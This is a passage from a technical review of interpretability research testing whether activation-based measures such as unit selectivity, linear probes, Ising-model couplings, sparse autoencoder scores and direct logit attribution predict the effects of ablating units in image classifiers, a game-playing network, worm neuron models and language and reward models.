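A unit is class-selective if it is much more active on one class of images than on the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether the selective units are also the important ones. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class and calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

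where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The measure is 0 if the unit is equally active on every class and 1 if it is active on only one. It requires nothing but a recording and the image labels, which puts it on level 1 of the ladder.

They zero-ablated units in three networks: a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer convolutional network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, the output of one filter at every position in the image. They chose zero because mean ablation did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks, the opposite of what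 Li and Janson later found in GPT-2 small. This is probably because these units used ReLU, so they often output zero anyway.

Selectivity predicted the damage poorly. Its rank correlation with the effect of ablation was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective feature maps did no more harm than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also reflects small amounts of information about many classes.

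One weakness of selectivity as a predictor is that it is a ratio, so it does not reflect how active the unit is overall. A unit that averages 0.003 on cats and 0.001 on everything else also scores 0.5, but zeroing it hardly changes its activation. The formula also leaves out the unit's outgoing weights.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected to using a network's overall performance to measure a unit's importance. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. To ablate a unit, they set its weights and bias to zero.

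One unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Every class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies, and a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in this layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

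Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that deleting more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Because the largest of 365 drops in class accuracy could be large by chance, they also ablated random directions in the same layer, each a mixture of all its units. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than ablating real units, which suggests that the units do specialise.

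Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class each ablation would hurt most. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two other copies, trained from different random initial weights. Given a unit's selectivity for every class, the classifier predicted the right class for 38.1% of units. It did about as well when given the correlation between the unit's activity and the predicted probability of each class (38.3%), or the overlap between the unit's activity and labelled objects in the images (38.7%). Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time.

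This is fairly strong evidence that activations are informative, because the test used networks that the classifier had never seen. However, the classifier misclassified about three units in five. Training it also required level 3 information, in the form of measured ablations from the first three networks, though it could then make predictions for a new network without deleting anything there.

The damage to individual classes also depends on how a network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in this layer, switching off randomly chosen units during training. Ablating any one unit then did much less damage to the class it affected most, because dropout had spread the information about each class over more units.

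### Weights, pairs and linear probes

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, which classified MNIST digits with 94.6% accuracy. They set each first-layer unit's incoming weights to zero, which amounts to zero ablation because the network had no biases.

The effect of ablation varied widely between units. Ablating unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and removed most of the network's ability to recognise the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Ablating unit 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mainly on the digit 1, and ablating unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4. Ablating unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

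They predicted the damage from ablating a unit by how much training had changed its incoming weights. They compared the weights before and after training with a Mann–Whitney test, which estimates how compatible two sets of numbers are with a single distribution. Ablating units whose weights had changed more did more damage, and ablating the four units whose weights had not changed significantly did little. The relationship also appeared across 400 units from 20 further networks. This makes sense if a unit becomes useful by learning, but it is evidence that weights predict damage, not that activations do. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted both the overall and the class-specific damage from ablating it, whereas selectivity predicted only the class-specific damage.

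Meyes and colleagues also ablated first-layer units in pairs, and ablating many of these pairs did more damage than the sum of the two separate ablations. When they ablated units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s it had still recognised after either ablation alone. Improvements could also exceed the sum. Ablating unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points and ablating unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but ablating both raised it by 5.16.

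An excess over the sum need not involve self-repair. These units cannot compensate for one another's deletion, because each receives input only from the image. The excess must arise later, either in the second layer or in the final choice of a digit. Two ablations can each weaken the correct answer without changing that choice, but change it when combined.

As with Optimal Brain Surgeon, adjusting the rest of the network after deleting units can greatly reduce the damage. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of a larger image classifier, VGG-19, then retrained the network for one pass through the training data. Its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among its five best guesses) was within one percentage point of the original. They repeated the procedure until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and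 the retrained network was still within 4 points.

*Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) tested linear probes, a more sophisticated way of picking important units from activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as the class of an image, from a network's activations. Units with large weights in the probe are supposed to be the important ones. In four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101), the paper found only a weak relationship between these units and the ones that mattered under ablation. Ablating highly selective units produced small losses, and only in some cases.

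The mismatch is unsurprising because the probe has its own weights, so a unit can affect the probe's output much more or much less than it affects the network's later layers. *Much Easier Said Than Done* did find a better predictor for groups of units, which combines selectivity with average activity. This fits the weakness in the selectivity formula, since zero ablation changes a unit's output by the amount of its activity.

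### A game-playing network and the Shapley value

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 units and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They used an evolutionary algorithm to set both its wiring and its weights. Twelve input units receive a compressed version of two frames of the game, and six output units correspond to the possible actions. The network averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

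Each unit and each connection was deleted on its own, and 8,192 games were played after each deletion. Deleting unit 0, which also removes all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect. But deleting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other deletion.

Unit 0 stands for "no action". Input unit −4 excites it, and a connection from unit 0 to itself inhibits it. Without that self-inhibition, unit 0 becomes so active that the agent mostly stops acting. If the input from −4 is also missing, the self-inhibition is no longer needed and the agent plays normally. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after a case in cats where a second brain lesion reversed the deficit from the first.

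To measure contributions across many combinations of deletions, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Start with all $n$ elements deleted, restore them one at a time in some order, and record how much the score changes when element $i$ returns. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order $R$:

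$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $v$ is the score with a given set of elements present, and $S_i(R)$ is the set that was restored before $i$.

The two connections into unit 0 are a good example if we simplify the agent's score to 1 for normal play and 0 for freezing.

| Connections present | Score |
|---|---|
| Self-inhibition and input from −4 | 1 |
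| Self-inhibition only | 1 |
| Input from −4 only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

Deleting the self-inhibition from the intact network lowers the score from 1 to 0, and deleting the input leaves it at 1. A connection's Shapley value is the change in score from restoring it, averaged over the two orders in which the connections can be restored. Restoring the self-inhibition first leaves the score at 1, and restoring it after the input raises the score from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is ½. Restoring the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is −½. The two values add up to 0, the difference between the scores with both connections and with neither.

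The Shapley value is closely related to the interaction terms from the theoretical results. For two units,

$$\gamma_a = d_a + \tfrac12 I_{ab}$$

so each unit gets the effect of deleting it alone plus half of the interaction. Here the interaction is −1, which takes ½ from each connection. With two backups, either of which is enough for a score of 1, both single effects are 0 but the interaction is 1, so each backup gets ½. In larger networks the rule is the same: all the units in an interaction share it equally.

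The full network has about $2\times10^{15}$ combinations of connections, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which covered around 70,000 different combinations of deletions. Only their single-deletion tests were exhaustive. Unit 0, which had seemed dispensable, had the highest Shapley value of any unit. The connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value, although deleting it alone had no particular effect.

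Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single deletions give a biased picture of causal contributions. They cite an earlier warning from Jonas and Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Some deletions stopped one particular game from starting, but it would have been wrong to conclude that those transistors were specific to that game.

Whether single deletions are "biased" depends on the question. A single deletion measures exactly the effect of deleting a unit from the intact network. A Shapley value averages a unit's effect over many networks that already lack other units, so it partly reflects damage that the intact network never suffers. Shapley values are better suited to finding redundancy and hidden conflicts, but success at predicting them would not count as success at predicting single deletions, or vice versa.

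The same experiment shows how different the two targets can be. Fakhar and Hilgetag recorded the correlations among all units before and after each single deletion and added up the changes. The deletions that changed the correlations most also lowered the score most, but the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. Even this comparison, which is on level 4 of the ladder, missed contributions that appear only when several elements are deleted.

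### Activity and contribution over time

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compared each unit's activity with its contribution to the network's output at every time step. If a network produces a series of numbers, one can calculate a separate Shapley value for each unit at each time step. This gives a curve for every unit, and the curves add up to the output.

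The first test fed 30 sine waves into a single artificial neuron. When the neuron simply added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it doubled the sum, the contributions doubled in size but kept the same shape. When it passed the sum through a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the contributions no longer had the shape of the waves.

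A example with two inputs illustrates why. Let $y = \tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ and $x_1 = 1$. If $x_2 = 0$, the contribution of $x_1$ is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. If $x_2 = 3$, the output is nearly at its ceiling without $x_1$. Restoring $x_1$ first still adds 0.76, but restoring it second adds only 0.004, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, falls to 0.38. Because $x_1$ is the same in both cases, a recording of it alone cannot determine its contribution, even for someone who knows that the next step is a tanh. The contribution also depends on $x_2$.

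Their main experiment used an echo state network with 36 hidden units. In this type of network, the connections among the hidden units are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the readout, the weights that combine the units' activations into an output. After learning to continue a chaotic time series, the network ran on its own output. Some units' activity correlated positively with their contributions, some negatively and some hardly at all. Unit 32 was almost inactive, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it made a large contribution to the output.

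Readout weights are part of the explanation. The unit with the largest readout weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, and the reverse was true of the unit with the smallest weight. Fakhar and colleagues found the same pattern in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. But readout weights don't explain the correlations near zero, because multiplying a curve by a constant cannot weaken its correlation with the original. Those correlations come from interactions among the hidden units, since removing one unit changes the later activity of the others.

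This is good evidence that raw activity can mislead, but weaker evidence about predictions that use more information. Fakhar and colleagues compared the contributions with activity alone, but the output is exactly the sum of each unit's activity times its readout weight, so anyone with the weights could calculate the direct effects. Their time series also makes the task unusually hard, because even a small disturbance can grow in a chaotic system that runs on its own output. However, they did find a mismatch in a second network, which generated simple sine waves.

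The network also shows that weight change is not a general measure of importance. Training did not change the hidden units' incoming weights, so a score like the one Meyes and colleagues used would rate all 36 units as unimportant.

### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

Observation does better in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of small transformers that learned to classify strings of parentheses as balanced or not. The training examples left the rule ambiguous. For example, the string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't properly nested. If the training examples include no such strings, a model could learn either to count the parentheses or to check their nesting, and would get every example right.

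Kaufmann and colleagues found that the models' attention patterns, an observational tool, could predict how the models behaved outside the training distribution. They present this as a challenge to the view that only intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

The result is relevant here, but predicting how a model responds to an unfamiliar string is easier than predicting the effect of a deletion, because the model is still intact and its units interact as they normally do. A dormant backup like the one in the ReLU network would not affect such a prediction, but it could ruin a prediction about ablation. Kaufmann and colleagues show that activations can distinguish between models that behave identically in training, but activations could be much worse at predicting what happens when a head is missing.

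### Ablating neurons in a statistical model of a worm

Another option is to fit a model to the recorded activity and ablate units in the model. Chen, Randi and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain*, did this for *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. They recorded calcium levels, which follow electrical activity, in immobilised worms and modelled groups of up to 50 neurons. At each moment, they classed each neuron's signal as rising, falling or flat.

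Fifty neurons with three states each have about $7\times10^{23}$ joint states, far too many to observe. Chen and colleagues therefore measured only how often each neuron was in each state and how often each pair of neurons were in the same state. Many probability distributions match those numbers. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no structure beyond what the measurements require:

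$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big[\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\delta_{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \sum_i\sum_r h_i^r\,\delta_{\sigma_i r}\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the state of neuron $i$, and $\delta$ is 1 if its two subscripts are equal and 0 otherwise. The field $h_i^r$ makes neuron $i$ more or less likely to be in state $r$, which is either rising or falling. The field for flat is fixed at 0. The coupling $J_{ij}$ makes neurons $i$ and $j$ more likely to be in the same state if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This three-state model is a Potts model. The version with two states per neuron is the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets.

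The model was not fitted to correlations among triplets of recorded neurons, but it predicted them with errors no more than 1.5 times the measurement error. It also predicted the state of one neuron from the states of the others, except in rare extreme cases.

Chen and colleagues then ablated each model neuron by removing its field and couplings from the formula, and separately clamped it by holding it in the flat state. Both changed the activity of neurons throughout the network, but ablation had a much smaller effect than clamping. They point out a similar pattern in real worms, where stimulating or silencing single neurons with light easily disturbs movement, while destroying them has a limited effect.

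A two-neuron example shows what these predictions assume. Suppose both neurons are active in 45% of the recording, both are silent in 45%, and each is active alone in 5%. Each matching state is nine times as common as each mismatched state, so $J = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$ and the fields are 0. If we clamp neuron 1 to silent, the model predicts that neuron 2 will be active 10% of the time instead of 50%. If we ablate neuron 1, neuron 2 still has a field of 0 and stays active 50% of the time.

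To predict what happens when neuron 1 is clamped silent, the model uses how often neuron 2 is active in the recording when neuron 1 happens to be silent. This prediction would be right if neuron 1 drives neuron 2. But if a third, unrecorded neuron drives both, silencing neuron 1 would leave neuron 2 active 50% of the time. This is a serious possibility when the model covers at most 50 of 302 neurons.

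Another problem is that the prediction for ablation depends on how the model is written. Suppose the coupling counted only the moments when both neurons are active, instead of all the moments when they agree. With a coupling of $\ln 81$ and fields of $-\ln 9$, the model would give each of the four states the same probability as before, so recordings could not be used to tell the two versions apart. But removing neuron 1 would now leave neuron 2 active only 10% of the time. The contrast that Chen and colleagues found between clamping and ablation may therefore partly reflect the form of the model they chose.

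A pairwise model can fit a network's activity well without containing the interactions that produce it. Those interactions determine the effect of a deletion, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the model will predict that effect. The review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) describes simulations of about 20 units that interacted only in groups of three or four. Pairwise models were typically still good approximations to the units' activity when those interactions were either weak or both strong and dense.

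Chen and colleagues did not test their ablation predictions on real worms, and left the comparison with real perturbations to future experiments. Their recordings did not identify individual neurons, so they could not even compare the fitted couplings with the worm's known wiring. No test of the model's ablation predictions appears to have been published since. Lee, Chen and Daniels (2021), in *Discovering sparse control strategies in C. elegans*, used the same kind of model to simulate much smaller disturbances, in which one neuron occasionally copies another's state. In their simulations, a few "pivotal" neurons accounted for most of the network's sensitivity, which was also a prediction for experimenters to check.

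The experimental data have since improved a great deal. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons in living worms with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from predictions based on the worm's anatomy, partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. These experiments activated neurons instead of removing them, and the predictions came from the wiring, not from a maximum-entropy model. But a fitted model needs to be tested against measurements of this kind. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* already compares a different model's simulated responses to stimulation with measured ones.

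## Activation-based scores tested against ablation in language models

Predictions about ablation are much easier to check in a language model than in a worm, because researchers can delete any unit and run the network again. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) fitted a pairwise model like that of Chen and colleagues to attention heads, then ablated a group of heads that the model had linked. This test, like several others in language models, comes from a recent single-author preprint.

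### Clustering heads by their attention

Xu studied Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, two open models with about a billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model called OLMoE. The prompts came in batches of 2,000. One batch consisted of artificial sequences with a repeated pattern that the model had to continue, and the other was natural text. The procedure had five steps:

1. On each prompt, take one token position and reduce each head to its largest attention weight there. This number is high if the head focuses on a single token and low if it spreads its attention.
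2. Compare the number with the head's own median over the batch. Record $s_i = +1$ if it is above the median and $s_i = -1$ otherwise, so that every head is "on" for half of the prompts.
3. Fit an Ising model, the two-state version of the worm model, by predicting each head's state from the states of all the others:

$$\log\frac{P(s_i=+1)}{P(s_i=-1)} = 2\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j + 2h_i$$

4. Sort the heads into clusters, so that heads with large couplings $J_{ij}$ (of either sign) tend to end up together.
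5. Zero-ablate one cluster and compare the damage with that from five random sets containing the same number of heads.

Step 1 discards which token the head attended to and what it wrote to the residual stream, and step 2 discards how focused the head usually is. This leaves only a record of which heads are unusually focused on the same prompts, which is a small amount of level 1 information.

A cluster passed if ablating it raised the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token), lowered accuracy and lowered the correct token's logit, with at least one of these effects well outside the range from ablating random sets.

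| Model and text | Heads in cluster | Change in loss, cluster | Change in loss, random sets (mean ± SD) | Change in right token's logit, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, prompts used for clustering | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 |
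| OLMoE, natural, other prompts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | +0.24 |

All four tests in Pythia and OLMo passed, although Xu calls the 25-head cluster a weak pass because its heads were spread over seven layers and were of several kinds.

Clustering failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. On natural text, OLMoE's clusters had almost no relation to the known types of head (an agreement of 0.006, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Xu suspected that different routes produced different patterns of attention, which cancelled out when pooled, and therefore divided the prompts into four groups by route. In one group of 637 prompts, agreement rose to 0.191, about the same as in the other models on artificial text. None of ten random divisions into four groups gave an agreement above 0.151, so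 the rise was probably not due to chance. But ablating the best cluster from this group lowered the loss, and lowered it more on the prompts outside the group.

Random ablations also lowered the loss on natural text in all three models, so improvement after ablation isn't limited to mixture-of-experts models. OLMo's loss before ablation was 6.03, even though it ranked the right token first on 28% of the prompts. It must have given the right token a tiny probability on many of the other prompts, and making such a model less confident can lower its loss.

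Ablating the OLMoE cluster changed the loss six to nine times as much as ablating random sets did, so the clustering had found unusually influential heads. But their effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. This is unsurprising, because a head's largest attention weight does not indicate whether its output makes the right answer more or less likely.

### How much the four passes show

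With only five random sets as controls, a cluster no different from a random set would still do more damage than all five one time in six. All four clusters in Pythia and OLMo did more damage than all their controls, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 attempts if the tests were independent. The clusters were therefore probably more important than random heads, but there could be other reasons for this.

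One is their position in the network. In the two tests on artificial text, Xu drew the random sets from the same layers as the cluster, and the cluster's loss was only about two standard deviations above theirs. The general procedure draws random sets from the whole model, whereas the natural-text clusters were in layers 0 and 1 of OLMo and layers 0 to 3 of Pythia. Early heads can be unusually important. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated every head of GPT-2 small on a copying task and found four of the five most important heads in the first two layers. A rule that picked early heads without recording any activations might therefore also have passed the natural-text tests. Huang controlled for this by comparing the selected heads with 1,000 random sets matched to them layer by layer, and measured the effects on prompts not used in the selection.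 Xu used the same prompts to find each of the four clusters and to test it.

The clusters also depended on labels that Xu already had for many heads, based on what they attend to, such as the first token or the previous one. Xu chose the number of clusters that agreed best with these labels, and favoured testing clusters whose labelled heads shared a label. Since the labels come from attention patterns, the procedure stays on level 1, but it is less unsupervised than it appears. The labels were also uninformative for Pythia's natural-text cluster, where only one of the nine heads had a recognised type and so the labelled heads agreed automatically.

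A more basic problem with the artificial batch is that the models could hardly do the task. OLMo gave the right token for 20 of the 2,000 sequences before the ablation and for 5 afterwards. Its loss before ablation was 9.47, while assigning equal probability to all of its roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. Because there was so little ability to continue the pattern before the five heads were ablated, a rise in loss afterwards may reflect general disruption. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly, yet ablating the heads selected for copying still lowered the log-probability of the correct answers by about 0.27, compared with 0.41 for copying.

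Changes in the right token's logit need care too. In Pythia on natural text, this logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu recommends the logit as the main measure and attributes the gap to later units that partly rebuilt the cluster's output. The definition of the loss suggests a simpler possibility:

$$\text{loss} = \log\sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{right}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. If the loss rose by 0.05 while $z_{\text{right}}$ fell by 3.00, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of other likely tokens therefore fell by nearly as much, and lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change any probability. The logit difference avoids this problem because a shift common to both names cancels. The drop in Pythia's accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence of harm.

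Even if all four passes are genuine, they are weak evidence of how well couplings predict ablation effects in general. Xu ablated only one cluster in each test, so the results don't show how many clusters matter or whether stronger couplings go with greater damage. The Ising model may also be unnecessary. In Pythia and OLMo, a simpler measure of how much two heads' states share matched the head labels about twice as well as the couplings did, but Xu did not ablate the clusters it would produce.

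Xu also tested a more familiar score, which measures how strongly a head attends to its characteristic target compared with other positions. Heads had to score at least 30 to count as a given type. Early in OLMo's training, the heads that would later attend to the first token scored only 0.6, yet ablating them lowered accuracy much more than ablating random heads did (6.1 standard deviations beyond the controls). Early in Pythia's training, heads that attend to the previous token already scored 74, but ablating them left accuracy unchanged and improved the loss. Each comparison again used five random sets, and the OLMo result rests on accuracy alone because the loss hardly changed. Still, the results show that a clear attention pattern can appear either before or after the point in training when ablating the head starts to do harm.

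### Features from sparse autoencoders

Heads do many things at once, so researchers often prefer a finer unit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is a direction and $f_j$ is its strength on the current input. For most $j$, $f_j$ is zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, and many features are active mainly on recognisable content, such as a particular name or language. Zero-ablating a feature subtracts $f_j d_j$ from $h$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged, including the part the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

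A feature that responds selectively to an input may have little effect on the model's output. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in GPT-2 small that respond to particular names in the IOI task. The more selective features tended to have smaller causal effects (correlation −0.56), and the model was still correct on 98% of prompts after fifteen of them were ablated together. This is a small study of one model, and the fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so most of the information remained after the ablation.

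Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ran a much larger test on one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Researchers commonly look for the features behind a behaviour by ranking them by how their activity varies with the behaviour across prompts. To predict the effect of ablation from this kind of association, Guo and colleagues used a linear probe. They regressed the log-probability of the right answer on the strength of the feature's direction at the last token, then multiplied the slope by the change that ablation would make in that strength. They compared this prediction with a first-order estimate from the gradient for each prompt.

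| Predicting the effect of ablating one feature | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Right sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correlation with measured effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with measured effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The probe's sign agreement is well below the 50% that coin-flipping would give. Many features are active only at earlier tokens, and the probe predicts no change for these because it reads only the last token. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, so the low agreement doesn't mean that reversing the probe's predictions would work well.

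Guo and colleagues also tried a fairer probe, which averaged the feature's strength over all positions in the prompt. This removed almost all of the zero predictions. They compared the new predictions with the gradient's, which usually have the right sign, rather than with measured ablations. The two disagreed in sign for 40% of features in GPT-2, 49% in Gemma-2-2B and 54% in Gemma-2-9B, so in those models the fairer probe was not much better than chance at predicting the sign. In Llama they disagreed for only 17%, though this figure comes from 23 cases.

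The difficulty arises partly because recordings cover so few directions. Guo and colleagues fitted the probes within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group they tested on had more than eleven prompts. The differences among eleven activation vectors span at most ten dimensions, and a feature's direction usually lies almost entirely outside that space. The researchers prove that the recording places no limit on the first-order effect of moving in such a direction, because one can always add to the output a linear function that is zero on every recorded activation and has any slope along that direction. The ReLU network had the same obstacle, since its recording contained no state resembling the ablated one. Larger groups would cover more dimensions, so the obstacle is partly due to the small samples.

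### Why average activity is not enough

A simpler idea is to multiply a feature's average activity by the output's average sensitivity to it. This can fail badly because a feature may be active on exactly the prompts where the output is sensitive to it. Let $z$ be the feature's activation at one position and $\Gamma$ the output's sensitivity to movement along its direction there. The first-order effect of zero ablation, averaged over prompts, is

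$$-\mathbb{E}[z\,\Gamma] = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]}_{M} \;\underbrace{-\,\mathrm{cov}(z,\Gamma)}_{C}$$

and the effects at different positions add up. $M$ uses only the two averages, while $C$ measures how activation and sensitivity vary together.

Suppose a feature has activation 4 on one prompt in four and 0 on the rest, and the output's sensitivity to it is 0.5 where it is active and −0.2 elsewhere. Ablating the feature lowers the output by 2 on the prompt where it is active and changes nothing on the other three, an average change of −0.5. The average activation is 1 and the average sensitivity is −0.025, so the estimate from the averages alone is $M = 0.025$, a slight rise in the output. The covariance term, $C = -0.525$, accounts for the difference.

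Guo and colleagues calculated both terms for features that a dependence-aware importance test had selected. The covariance term was larger than the mean term in 52% of cases in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma-2-2B, 39% in Gemma-2-9B and 17% in Llama. Adding it reversed the predicted sign in 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of cases respectively.

These shares are uncertain because the groups of prompts were small. The covariance term differed significantly from zero in about half of the GPT-2 cases, but in only 27 of 227 in Gemma-2-2B and 58 of 447 in Gemma-2-9B. The shares also depend on the choice of features. Among features that were often active at the last token and had large probe coefficients, the covariance term was larger in only 3% to 4% of cases in the Gemma models. That makes sense, because the activations of rarely active features vary more relative to their mean, which leaves more room for covariance.

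### Choosing features instead of predicting effects

A score can predict the sizes and signs of ablation effects poorly but still be good enough to find important features. Guo and colleagues used several scores to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. The probe did especially badly. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating its sets changed the log-probability of the answer by 0.028 standard deviations, compared with 2.165 for the gradient's sets.

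The dependence-aware importance test did better, even though it uses only activations and outputs. Gradient-chosen sets still had larger effects in 23 of the 28 combinations, but their average advantage was uncertain (0.49, 95% interval −0.18 to 1.44), and in Gemma-2-2B the sets chosen by the importance test had larger effects on average. Activations may therefore contain more information about which features matter than correlations or probes extract.

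The importance test can still rank a feature first when ablating another has a larger effect. For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature changes this to 0.353, whereas ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raises it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required the gradient-based choice to do better, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

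### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution, another common score, uses the weights as well as the activations. It computes a unit's direct effect by taking the dot product of the vector the unit writes to the residual stream and the direction that favours the answer. For the IOI task, that direction is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". If a head writes $(3, 1)$ to a two-dimensional stream and the direction is $(0.5, -0.5)$, the head contributes $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ to the logit difference, ignoring the final rescaling.

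Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied the method to reward models, which score how good a reply is and which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model has a single output number, so there is only one direction to consider. Writing it as $w_r$, the reward is

$$r = w_r^\top h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w_r^\top \mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)} + w_r^\top \mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big) + b_r$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the token's initial vector, $\mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)}$ and $\mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $\ell$ add to the stream, and $b_r$ is a constant.

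The two models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each have 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, giving 64 attention and MLP layers to compare. Nadaf took a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt, copied each layer's activations from the rejected reply into the run on the preferred one, and measured the change in reward. The rank correlation between the size of this change and the size of the direct attribution averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM.

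| Pair of replies tests | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

The comparison uses only three pairs of replies per model, and each correlation comes from a single pair. Nadaf ran the attribution on hundreds of pairs, but a full set of patches took about half an hour per pair.

Some mismatch is inevitable because direct attribution leaves out a unit's effects through later units, which make up most of an early layer's effect. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, while the first two MLPs and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects. Nadaf suggests that the late MLPs have little patching effect because parallel paths compensate for them, which would be a kind of self-repair.

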